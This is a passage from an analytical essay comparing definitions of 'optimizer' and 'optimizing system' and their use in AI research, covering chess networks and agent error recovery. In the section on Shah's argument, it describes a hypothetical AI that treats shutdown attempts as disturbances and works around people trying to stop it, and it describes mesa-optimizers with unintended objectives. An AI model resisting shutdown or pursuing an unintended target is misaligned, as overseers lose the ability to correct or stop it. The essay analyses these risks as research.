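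This is close to Flint's idea of recovery, but for Yudkowsky it concerns what an observer can predict. He accepts that a powerful enough mind could predict people mechanically without needing to regard them as optimizers.

### By chance compared with what?

Outcomes are rarely all equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the simple count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action. An outcome scores 2 bits if the default probability of getting an outcome at least as good is a quarter.

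One reader objected that finding the right default distribution is nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the distribution has to reflect this for the score to mean anything. Another argued that someone who knew exactly how a system worked would never be surprised by its results, so nothing would count as an optimizer. Altair replied that the distribution should describe what one would expect if no optimizer were present, and that learning how the optimizer works doesn't change this expectation.

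The score can also be high when the task is easy. One reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and another that dispenses a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first earns far more bits. Altair's general defence was that the score measures how much optimization has occurred and does not define it, just as length is a property of objects and not a definition of "object".

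*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also explores measures that account for how much better one outcome is than another. One version uses the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with utility measured from the worst outcome. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. The best supplies three quarters of the total, so reaching it scores 0.4 bits. Adding an outcome worth −100 that has no chance of happening raises the score for the same achievement to 1.6 bits.

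Another version, based on work by Wentworth, translates utilities into probabilities. Doubling all the utilities doubles its scores, even though the best choices stay the same. The post ends without a satisfactory measure.

### Does the state improve over time?

Altair's definition adds time to Yudkowsky's ordering of states. A system optimizes, relative to a given ordering, if its state moves up that ordering, even if nobody prefers the higher states. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page by Dovetail, counts a ball rolling down a hill as optimizing.

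An ordering gives the direction of a change but not its size. To measure size, Altair adds a reference distribution, which plays the same role as the default distribution. If p is the probability under this distribution of a state at least as good as the initial state, and q is the probability of one at least as good as the final state, the system has gained log₂(p/q) bits.

In the fence example, suppose the reference distribution makes all 2,001 widths equally likely. When gradient descent starts at 4 metres, 1,201 widths are at least as good as its estimate. The first step moves the estimate to 7 metres and leaves 601 such widths, and the second moves it to 8.5 metres and leaves 301. Each step gains about one bit because it halves the distance to the answer.

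The number of bits the ball gains also depends on the choice of distribution. It gains many if we know only that it will land somewhere in a large region, because finding it at the lowest point would be surprising, but almost none if we already know about the valley and expect to find it there.

The most obvious objection is that any trajectory moves up some ordering, since an observer can construct one afterwards that ranks the final state highest. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, answers by comparing the problem to judging whether a coin is fair.

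A fair coin has the same chance, 1 in 1,048,576, of producing any particular sequence of 20 tosses. Yet 20 heads in a row suggest a rigged coin, because "this coin always lands heads" is a simple hypothesis that was somewhat plausible beforehand. If its prior probability was 1 in 10,000, the 20 heads make it about 105 times as likely as a fair coin. A coin rigged to produce one particular jumbled sequence would explain that sequence just as well, but there are about a million such hypotheses, and each is very implausible beforehand.

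An ordering invented to fit the outcome deserves little credence. Altair proposes judging simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. A final state with a short description is evidence that something other than chance produced it.

Dingle and Hutter (2026) give this idea some support in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*. They argue that, under certain circumstances, the best and worst solutions to a problem are especially likely to be simple. But we can't tell from a simple final state which ordering a system was moving up, because the same state may rank highest in several.

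Altair's draft mentions two other signs that a process is an optimizer: it keeps achieving the same thing in other environments, and it contains an encoded goal, sensors, and actuators that respond to them. Altair therefore treats robustness as evidence of optimization, while Flint includes it in the definition.

Bagiński (2024), in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, argues that an ordering alone provides too little information. One can't average positions in an ordering, so comparing two systems requires a further choice, such as judging both at a fixed time or by the worst state each passes through. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before would exclude systems that temporarily get worse before improving, as neural networks sometimes do in training.

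An ordering of states also can't always rank programs whose results depend on chance. Suppose one program reaches the best state half the time and the third-best the other half, while another always reaches the second-best. Which program is better depends on how much better each state is than the next, which an ordering doesn't specify. Altair's bits would supply those numbers, but Bagiński objects that comparing programs by expected bits amounts to maximizing a reward, which casts doubt on the usefulness of starting from an ordering.

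Altair had already argued in 2023 that only agents need such numbers, because they choose between actions with uncertain results. By contrast, gradient descent just follows the slope downhill. This argument helps decide whether a system optimizes, but not which of two systems optimizes more. *Order-theoretic optimization* acknowledges that comparing strengths usually requires a probability measure or a utility function.

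### What happens inside the system?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal workings. It must search through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer under this definition because it doesn't search. The optimizer was the person who searched for a way to keep the water in.

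"Risks from Learned Optimization" discusses neural networks that training turns into optimizers, which it calls mesa-optimizers. Suppose training rewards a program for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. A program that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will behave identically in these mazes, even though their internal objectives differ. Their behavior would differ if the doors were blue.

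Hubinger and colleagues' definition classifies trees differently from Flint's. Flint uses a tree as a model case of an optimizing system, whereas Hubinger and colleagues give plants as an example of organisms that merely carry out rules that evolution selected. They acknowledge in a footnote that their real worry is systems that push toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

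Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in response. He thinks the definition covers selection but leaves out control. A selection process gets direct feedback on each option, and only its final output matters. A controller takes one path, so its target is small only compared with what might have happened but didn't. A controller also doesn't need to represent its objective anywhere.

Demski tries several ways to make the distinction between selection and control precise, and finds exceptions to each. One proposed difference is that in control, unlike selection, every choice has consequences. But natural selection seems to him clearly a selection process, even though its candidates are organisms that live and die in the real world. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, from inside and from outside, rather than two kinds of system.

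In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, Wentworth (2021) thinks a different distinction is usually the right one. Suppose someone wants to find which rock in a pile is the heaviest without outweighing a reference weight. They can use a balance to compare each rock with the reference and with the best rock so far. Or they can weigh everything first, make the same comparisons in a spreadsheet and then fetch the rock they picked. Both searches use the same algorithm, but the first takes place in the world ("the territory") and the second in a model ("the map").

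The spreadsheet can be reused, for example to find the lightest rock, but it may be wrong if the scale drifts or someone confuses two rocks. The other search needs only a working balance. Both searches are selection by Demski's description, because both try many rocks and only the final choice matters.

In Manheim's third category, direct solution, the answer depends entirely on the mathematical model. If the equations for a rocket leave out air resistance, the calculation gives the best design for a rocket that flies in a vacuum.

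Manheim sees the categories as a continuum. For example, engineers might calculate a rough design directly, refine it by simulating many variants, build and test a few of them, and use a controller to steer the one they launch. He places gradient descent between selection and control because it moves through the possibilities step by step, but considers it selection in nearly all its uses.

### Six cases compared

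The table applies five of these definitions to six cases, some of which their authors didn't discuss. The bottle cap is on a bottle of water, and the thermostat includes its heater and room.

| Case | Flint | Yudkowsky | Altair | Hubinger and colleagues | Demski |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Selection |
| Closed-form solver | No | Same score as gradient descent | Depends on what counts as the state | Probably not | Unclear |
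| Exhaustive enumeration | Partly | Same score as gradient descent | Yes, for the best option so far | Yes | Selection |
| Thermostat | Yes | Scores, but has a simpler explanation | Yes | No | Control |
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | Scores, but has a simpler explanation | Yes | No | Probably neither |
| Bottle cap | No | Depends on the default | No | No | Barely, if at all |

Flint excludes a closed-form solver because it can't recover from an error partway through, but he would include one that runs in a loop. Under Altair's definition, the answer depends on which part of the computer one watches. If the output cell contains 4 and the solver overwrites it with 10, the cell's contents move up the ordering by 10.2 bits in one step. If the cell already contains 10, nothing improves. Altair's definition classifies a lookup table that writes to the same cell in the same way.

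Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function represented explicitly within the system. The solver stores its objective function explicitly, but it doesn't meet the definition if algebra isn't a search.

Demski's essay gives reasons to classify the solver as either control or selection. He writes that if trying options takes too many resources, a search becomes pure control, and the system has to pick one option using whatever it knows about the objective, perhaps the objective's source code. That describes the solver well. But only its final output matters, which is typical of selection. Manheim's extra category is useful for this case.

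**Exhaustive enumeration.** Suppose a program checks widths of 0, 1, 2 metres and so on up to 20, and records the best so far. If someone changes the record to 3 metres after the program has checked 5, it still finds the best width, 10 metres. If they change it after the program has checked 12, it outputs 13, because it doesn't go back. So under Flint's definition, the program can correct this error only during the first half of its run. Under Altair's definition, the program counts as optimizing if one watches the record, which never gets worse, but not if one watches the width being checked, which improves up to 10 metres and then gets worse.

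Flint's definition includes the thermostat because the room returns to the set temperature after someone opens a window. If temperatures from 0 to 40°C would be equally likely without the thermostat, keeping the room within a degree of 20°C scores 4.3 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. But a description of the switch and heater predicts the thermostat's behavior well, so there is little reason to call it an optimizer.

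The thermostat has a dial that represents its target, but it doesn't search, so it doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Wentworth counts it as a search in the world. One reader complained that he never explains what "search" means, which makes his classification hard to assess. Manheim takes nearly the opposite view, that most existing control systems don't optimize much and simply carry out an adaptive program.

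**Ball in a valley.** Wentworth also counts water flowing downhill as a search in the world, so he would presumably count the ball too. Demski doesn't discuss the ball, but he considers bottle caps essentially inanimate because they have no meaningful sensors or actuators, and a ball has none either.

On Yudkowsky's measure, a bottle cap's score depends on the default it is compared with. The score is high if the default is an open bottle that someone might knock over, because all the water staying inside is then unlikely, and zero if the default is a sealed bottle. His requirement that there be no better explanation rules out the cap as an optimizer in either case. On Altair's definition, the water may already be in a highly ranked state, but it never moves up the ranking. Demski thinks it may be possible to measure "control power" in a way that gives bottle caps a very low score and thermostats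 a high one.

### Outcome, process or structure

Yudkowsky's measure requires only the final state, an ordering and a default distribution. Altair's definition requires comparing states from one run. Flint's definition also depends on what would happen in other runs, including disturbed ones that never take place. The definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires knowing which algorithm is running.

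Suppose a program finds the best width for the farmer's fence by gradient descent, and a programmer replaces the gradient descent with a lookup table that gives the same answer. Yudkowsky's score stays the same, but the program no longer searches, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires, or corrects errors, as Flint's requires.

Now suppose the programmer keeps gradient descent but adds the safety check that halts the program when something tampers with its estimate. Yudkowsky, Altair, and Hubinger and colleagues would all classify the program as before, because an undisturbed run goes through the same steps and gives the same answer, and none of their definitions requires recovery from disturbance. The program becomes a much weaker case of optimization only under Flint's definition.

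A more recent account is closer to Flint's. Daniel C describes a typical case of optimization as an agent giving its environment an attractor, as when a skilled chess player steers many mid-game positions toward checkmate. He measures the effect by how much it reduces uncertainty about the final state. His account requires convergence from many starting points but has no separate condition about disturbances.

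In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a theorem that partly connects results to internal structure. Under the theorem, a controller can reduce uncertainty about a system's state, measured in bits, by at most the largest reduction any fixed action could achieve plus the information the controller has about the state.

Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a person can either turn it over or leave it alone. Doing either without looking leaves one bit of uncertainty about which side is up, so someone who always ends up with heads must have at least one bit of information about the coin. But a ball rolls to the same place in a valley from anywhere on the slopes, and this requires no information about where the ball started. A narrow range of outcomes is therefore evidence of something like a model inside the system only if no fixed action could have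 produced that range.

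## Should the technical term depart from ordinary usage, and what does AI research gain?

Flint conceded that his definition excludes things people ordinarily call optimization, but he kept it. That choice may be justified. Scientists often change what an everyday word covers, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out criteria for when such a change is worthwhile. By those criteria, the case for Flint's definition depends largely on how useful it is to people who study AI.

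### Carnap on fish and whales

Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a rough concept with a more exact one for use in a theory. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, describes two steps. The first is to pin down, with examples, which use of the old word is at issue, and the second is to state rules for using the new concept.

One of Carnap's standard examples is "fish". Ordinary speakers once thought whales were clear cases of fish, and a fishmonger can manage well with a rough idea of what a fish is. Biologists replaced the ordinary concept with one that Carnap labelled *piscis*, which Brun simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". The new concept excludes whales because they are warm-blooded.

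Carnap judged a new concept by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

- Similarity means that people can use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters for their purpose. The whales show how much departure Carnap allowed.
- Exactness means that the rules for using the new concept leave less room for doubt.
- Fruitfulness means that the new concept appears in many general statements. A biologist who learns that an animal is a fish in the new sense can expect it to have gills, which does not follow in the old sense because whales have lungs.
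- Simplicity decides between candidates that do about equally well on the other three.

Carnap thought that a concept could have more than one correct replacement. His work on confirmation produced two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis when the hypothesis is very likely given the evidence, but also when the evidence makes it likelier than before. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure that a patient has flu, and a test result lowers this to 90%. The result confirms the hypothesis in the first sense but counts against it in the second. Some plausible principles about confirmation hold only in the first sense and others only in the second, and combining them can lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Carnap avoided this by keeping the two senses apart.

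"Optimization" arguably has the same fault. It can mean finding the best option, or steering the world into a narrow range of outcomes and keeping it there. Wentworth's solver does the first and a thermostat does the second. A single definition meant to cover both senses will face counterexamples from each.

### Flint's reply as a claim of fruitfulness

In Carnap's terms, Flint was claiming in his reply to Wentworth that his concept is fruitful enough in the study of AI to make up for being less similar to ordinary usage. His concept excludes the one-shot solver, much as the zoological concept of fish excludes whales, which people used to call fish.

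The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to explication in general, because he thought that replacing the concept in a philosophical question changes the subject. Carnap replied that many such questions arise only because ordinary language is vague, and disappear when stated more precisely. Wentworth could make the same complaint as Strawson, since he asked about optimizers and Flint answered by saying what Flint found more interesting.

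Carnap's reply only partly helps Flint, because a concept needs explication only if it is too unclear for the purpose at hand. The mathematical concept of an optimization problem is already exact, so it doesn't need any. Under Boyd and Vandenberghe's definition, x = 2, y = 1 is unambiguously a solution to the problem Wentworth's solver received.

Flint could avoid the difficulty at Carnap's first step by narrowing which use of the word he is defining. When the logician Alfred Tarski defined truth, he covered "true" as it applies to sentences and excluded uses such as "true friend". Flint could likewise say that he is defining what AI researchers mean when they talk about a process steering the world, and exclude what mathematicians mean by an optimization problem. The solver would then not be a counterexample. But *The ground of optimization* is about what identifies an algorithm as an optimization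 algorithm as well as what identifies a process as an optimization process, so Flint would have to drop the question about algorithms.

By Carnap's other criteria, the definition is simple enough to fit in a sentence but only moderately exact. Two people can describe the same gas or billiard table differently and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is optimizing.

### The cost of a familiar word

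Brun points out that the old concept and its replacement remain two concepts even if they share a word. Sharing a word is risky because readers carry over its old associations. One commenter on Flint's essay observed that "optimize" suggests making something better, whereas a target configuration set need not be better than anything. The commenter thought the same suggestion had already encouraged people to rank human races in discussions of natural selection.

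A reader can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a company promises a regulator that it will list every optimizer in its AI system. Under Flint's concept, it can leave out a program that calculates the most profitable price for a drug in one pass, but must include the thermostat in the server room. The regulator would probably expect the opposite.

Readers may recognize Flint's "optimizing system" as a technical term, but Dovetail uses the same phrase for systems that move up an ordering of states, so it already has two technical meanings.

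One reader of the exchange between Flint and Wentworth proposed using two separate terms instead. A "maximizer" would find the highest value of an objective function, without reference to time. An "optimizer" would start from some state and find one with a higher value. The distinction seems sensible because a hill-climbing program that gets stuck on a minor peak would be an optimizer but not a maximizer.

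The proposal would settle the argument about the solver, but it conflicts with usage at least as much as Flint's does. An optimum is by definition the best value, and economists and AI researchers already use "utility maximizer" for an agent that chooses actions over time. Nor does the proposal isolate the property that interests Flint:

| Program | Finds the best value if undisturbed | Improves a guess step by step | Recovers if someone changes its working numbers |
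|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's solver | Yes | No | No |
| The same solver in an endless loop | Yes | No | Yes, on the next pass |
| Gradient descent on the farmer's fence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary conjugate gradient method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hill climbing stuck on a minor peak | No | Yes | Yes, but to the minor peak |

The middle two columns correspond to "maximizer" and "optimizer", and neither predicts the last column. The same reader considered calling stepwise processes "improvers", a word with no other technical meaning, but thought people would be slower to understand it. For the last column, the term "error-correcting" already exists, and it usefully prompts readers to ask which errors are corrected.

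### Shah's argument about AI risk

Rohin Shah made the strongest case that Flint's terms are fruitful, using them to restate several arguments about AI soon after the essay appeared. Shah defines a task as an environment together with a target configuration set, such as a workshop and the arrangements in which it contains a finished chair. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target. It performs better if the system reaches the target faster or withstands more perturbations. Its intelligence is more general if it solves more tasks of more kinds.

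On this account, AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable. People will give systems that are more general more of the economically useful tasks. These systems will also withstand more perturbations, and an attempt to switch one off is a perturbation. If a system's target differs from what people wanted, the system may return to that target whatever people do.

This argument doesn't assume that an AI has desires, or that anyone could find a goal written down inside it. It does require that robustness to one kind of disturbance extend to others, which isn't guaranteed. The square-root program recovers when someone overwrites its estimate, but it doesn't resist being switched off. Shah says only that the perturbations may include attempts to turn the AI off.

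There is some reason to expect a system that corrects for ordinary disturbances to also work around people's attempts to stop it, because in most useful work those disturbances include people. A warehouse robot has to get around workers who happen to be in its way. Unless its designers have taught it the difference, it will also get around a worker who stands there to stop it.

Shah noticed that the definition of a task-solving AI is too broad. An accountant and a spreadsheet together form an optimizing system for correct accounts, so the spreadsheet counts as a task-solving AI. Shah suggested also requiring the combined system to withstand changes in human behaviour. That would probably exclude the spreadsheet, since the accounts stop improving when the accountant stops working.

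Other ideas were hard to express in Flint's framework. Many researchers want an AI that is trying to do what its user wants, but the framework has no concept of trying. As a substitute, Flint suggested that adding a well-behaved AI to a system containing a person pursuing a goal should leave the target set unchanged and affect only how quickly or reliably the system reaches it. He agreed that this criterion captures little about the AI's intentions.

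### Kosoy's objection

Kosoy's view that agency requires learning as well as optimization challenges the usefulness of the whole category. Suppose an electrician has connected a thermostat to a cooler by mistake. When the room is too cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on, and the room gets colder. A controller that learns would detect the drop in temperature and do the opposite next time.

Flint could answer that his definition captures this difference. If the basin can include rooms with either kind of wiring, the learning controller reaches its target from all of them and the thermostat from only half, so learning widens the basin. But the definition doesn't distinguish width gained through learning from any other width, whereas Kosoy holds that learning separates AI from the other dangers that fit the definition, such as pandemics.

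An intervention against a pandemic or a misdirected AI only delays it if the system stays inside its basin. If each infected person infects three others, halving everyone's contacts leaves 1.5 new infections per case and the disease keeps spreading. Cutting contacts by three quarters leaves 0.75, and it dies out. The principle holds for optimizing systems in general, but it follows from the meaning of "basin", so it is weak evidence of fruitfulness. Vaccines and quarantine have no obvious counterpart in the training of neural networks.

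Flint claims that optimizing systems are a useful class, narrower than AI services in general and wider than goal-directed agents. Kosoy asks for an example of an AI that is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, and points out that Flint offers trees, which are not AI. Kosoy agrees that dangerous systems include some that nobody designed as agents, but for a different reason, because agency can arise in a powerful system without anyone intending it.

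### Answers in a single pass

Shah and Kosoy both have in mind systems that act and respond to what happens. But much of what neural networks do happens in a single forward pass, which runs the input through the layers once to produce an answer. A network can learn to solve optimization problems this way. Researchers call this amortized optimization because the computation used in training is spread over many later problems.

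Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, starts with a family of problems, where each context x has an objective f(y; x) to minimize over y. Training produces a model that predicts the minimizer, y\*(x), from x. Amos calls the model fully amortized if it never uses f after training, and semi-amortized if it does, typically to refine its prediction iteratively.

If the amount of fencing varies in the farmer's problem, a model can learn from solved examples (20 metres, width 5; 40 metres, width 10; 100 metres, width 25) to multiply the length of fencing by 0.25. Given 52 metres, it answers 13 without calculating an area. If a fault changes the learned multiplier to 0.3, the fully amortized model answers 15.6 and stops. A semi-amortized model could take 15.6 as its first guess and follow the slope of the area as before, moving to 14.3, 13.65 and 13.33 on its way to 13.

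Full amortization is attractive because it is fast. In one of Amos's examples, a trained model handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, contrasts amortized optimizers with direct ones, which respond to each new situation by optimizing on the spot. This sense of "direct" differs from the one in "direct method". Gradient descent is iterative and Wentworth's solver is not, but both are direct optimizers in Conjecture's sense because both work from the objective they are given.

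Conjecture expects the two kinds of optimizer to fail in different ways. A direct optimizer with more computing time can behave in ways unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends heavily on its objective. An amortized optimizer generalizes from its training examples and will probably stay closer to them, so the choice of examples matters too. Conjecture also expects advanced AI to combine the two, as people do when they mostly act from habit but plan when something is new and difficult.

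This distinction may be more informative than Flint's for anyone worried about AI. It separates a planner that searches for new strategies from a network that repeats old ones. Flint's error-correction criterion instead separates gradient descent from a one-shot solver, even though both optimize directly.

### A chess player without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* used chess to show how capable an amortized system could be. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million human games. Stockfish, a leading engine that searches many moves ahead, supplied about 15 billion estimates of how good each possible move was, and the network learned to predict these estimates without searching.

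On the website Lichess, the model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans and a rating of 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, while Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds per move, solved 99.8%. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the model's training data, so it had not simply memorized them.

Although described as "without search", the program exhaustively enumerates the legal moves, one move deep. It runs its network once for each move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest predicted value. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, is a purer case of playing without search, because it rates all the legal moves in a single pass. It was about as strong in a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, with a rating of 2292.

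Search still helped a great deal. When Leela examined 400 continuations before each move, its rating rose to 2858, a gain that should give it about 96% of the points in a match against the version without search. The top-ranked computer engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a scale that isn't comparable with the earlier figures.

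### Look-ahead inside the network

Researchers have since found that Leela's single pass involves some looking ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. A simple probe could use the numbers inside Leela's network to predict the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy.

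Their main experiment is close to Flint's test of reaching into a running program. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied the internal numbers for one square, and pasted them partway through a run on the original board. For the square where the player's second move would land, the effect was typically enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Among nearly all the other squares, even the largest effect was on average only enough to cut it to about 37%. The later layers did not repair the damage, so the network looks ahead without correcting this kind of error.

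Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence of several lines of play at once. Both varied greatly between positions. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced largely separate pathways for different candidate moves in a newer Leela network.

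Conjecture argued in its post that powerful search is hard to fit inside a pass of fixed length, because search needs repetition and branching. A commenter replied that nobody knows enough about such networks to be confident of this. The chess results partly support the commenter, because they show that some look-ahead does fit. They also show that this look-ahead can be unreliable. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White could checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%.

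Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranks first partway through Leela's network but not at the end. The look-ahead works normally in these puzzles, but later layers override it in favour of safer play. Weakening this bias toward safety recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

In 97% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of who is winning could have been used to catch the mistake, because it rates the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. But getting those ratings requires playing out each move and running the network again on the resulting positions, which can't happen within a single pass. When Leela searches for long enough, it recovers the forgotten solutions.

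By contrast, a network that plays a whole game receives a fresh input each time, like the network in Flint's self-driving car, so if someone shifts a pawn between turns, it plays on from the new position.

### Agents that observe and retry

AI agents work in a loop of this kind. A language model chooses an action, such as sending a command to another program, reads the result and chooses again. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran a test very close to Flint's bit-flip test on such agents. Before each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight among the model's billions, and the damage stayed in place for the whole run.

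Some faults led to malformed commands. Agents built on two Qwen models still completed the task in about a quarter of the runs where this happened, and those built on a third model, Granite, did so in 3.3%. They recovered either by noticing that the change they wanted hadn't occurred or by comparing the command with the tool's specification. The faulty weight stayed faulty, but the agents could recover because the environment and the specification were intact, much as Gauss–Seidel iteration recovers because the original equations are intact.

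Other faults made the model repeat a single token (a word or part of one) until it reached its limit. No agent recovered, partly because the test's rules ended a run after any turn without a valid action.

Agents also correct their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in records of agents using computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them without help. In one case, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA", the code for Seattle, into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed one step later and returned to the airline's page to resume the search.

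In 172 of the 725 recoveries, Duan and colleagues found no point at which the agent recognized its error. It carried on with the task until the problem was gone. The square-root program similarly recovers without a routine for detecting interference. The recovery rate was 55% for tasks on a simulated desktop and 33% for a separate set of web tasks, though the records of the web tasks had no screenshots, which may have made recoveries harder to confirm.

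A loop helps much less when nothing looks wrong. Rubey and colleagues found that some faults produced valid commands with the wrong content, such as a misread number. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested agents with deliberately altered information and reports that they often passed it on without recognizing the change. It also reports that successful runs could take substantially more computation than undisturbed ones. The benchmark *When Tools Fail* (2026) likewise distinguishes broken tools that return an error message from those that return a plausible wrong answer, and either fault may last for one call or permanently. Trying again is enough only if the fault is temporary and the agent can tell that something went wrong.

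This research is the best evidence that Flint's definition is fruitful. The same language model can fail to correct an error within one pass but correct it over several, and people who deploy agents need to know which errors it can correct in each case. But the researchers got their results by specifying particular faults and measuring recovery from each, without having to decide whether an agent or a one-shot solver is an optimizing system.

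### Solvers inside a larger solver

Wentworth replied to Flint that the iteration inside the quadratic formula solves only a subproblem. He warned that an AI might work the same way on a larger scale, using iterative optimizers on subproblems and combining their results without iterating. Even if those optimizers pursued the right goals, the whole AI might not. Wentworth thinks much reasoning has this structure, because people break a problem with many variables into smaller, connected problems.

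Suppose an AI must choose between two roads for a delivery. For each road, an iterative solver adjusts the van's speed until fuel use stops falling, which gives 8 litres for the north road and 10 for the south. The program compares the two numbers once and sends the van north, past a school that the company had promised residents it would avoid. Both solvers worked correctly, and either would have recovered if someone had altered its estimate of the best speed. The mistake is in the comparison, which ignores the promise and involves no iteration.

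An inspector who used error correction to locate the optimizers in this program would find the two speed solvers, check their objectives and approve them. Flint can object that his definition is about whole systems and was never meant for picking out components. But the whole program is also a one-shot solver when it plans a route and halts, so his definition does not count it as optimizing the choice of road. The program would count if the van reported its position and the program planned again after every diversion, because it would then send the van back toward the school each time someone turned it away.
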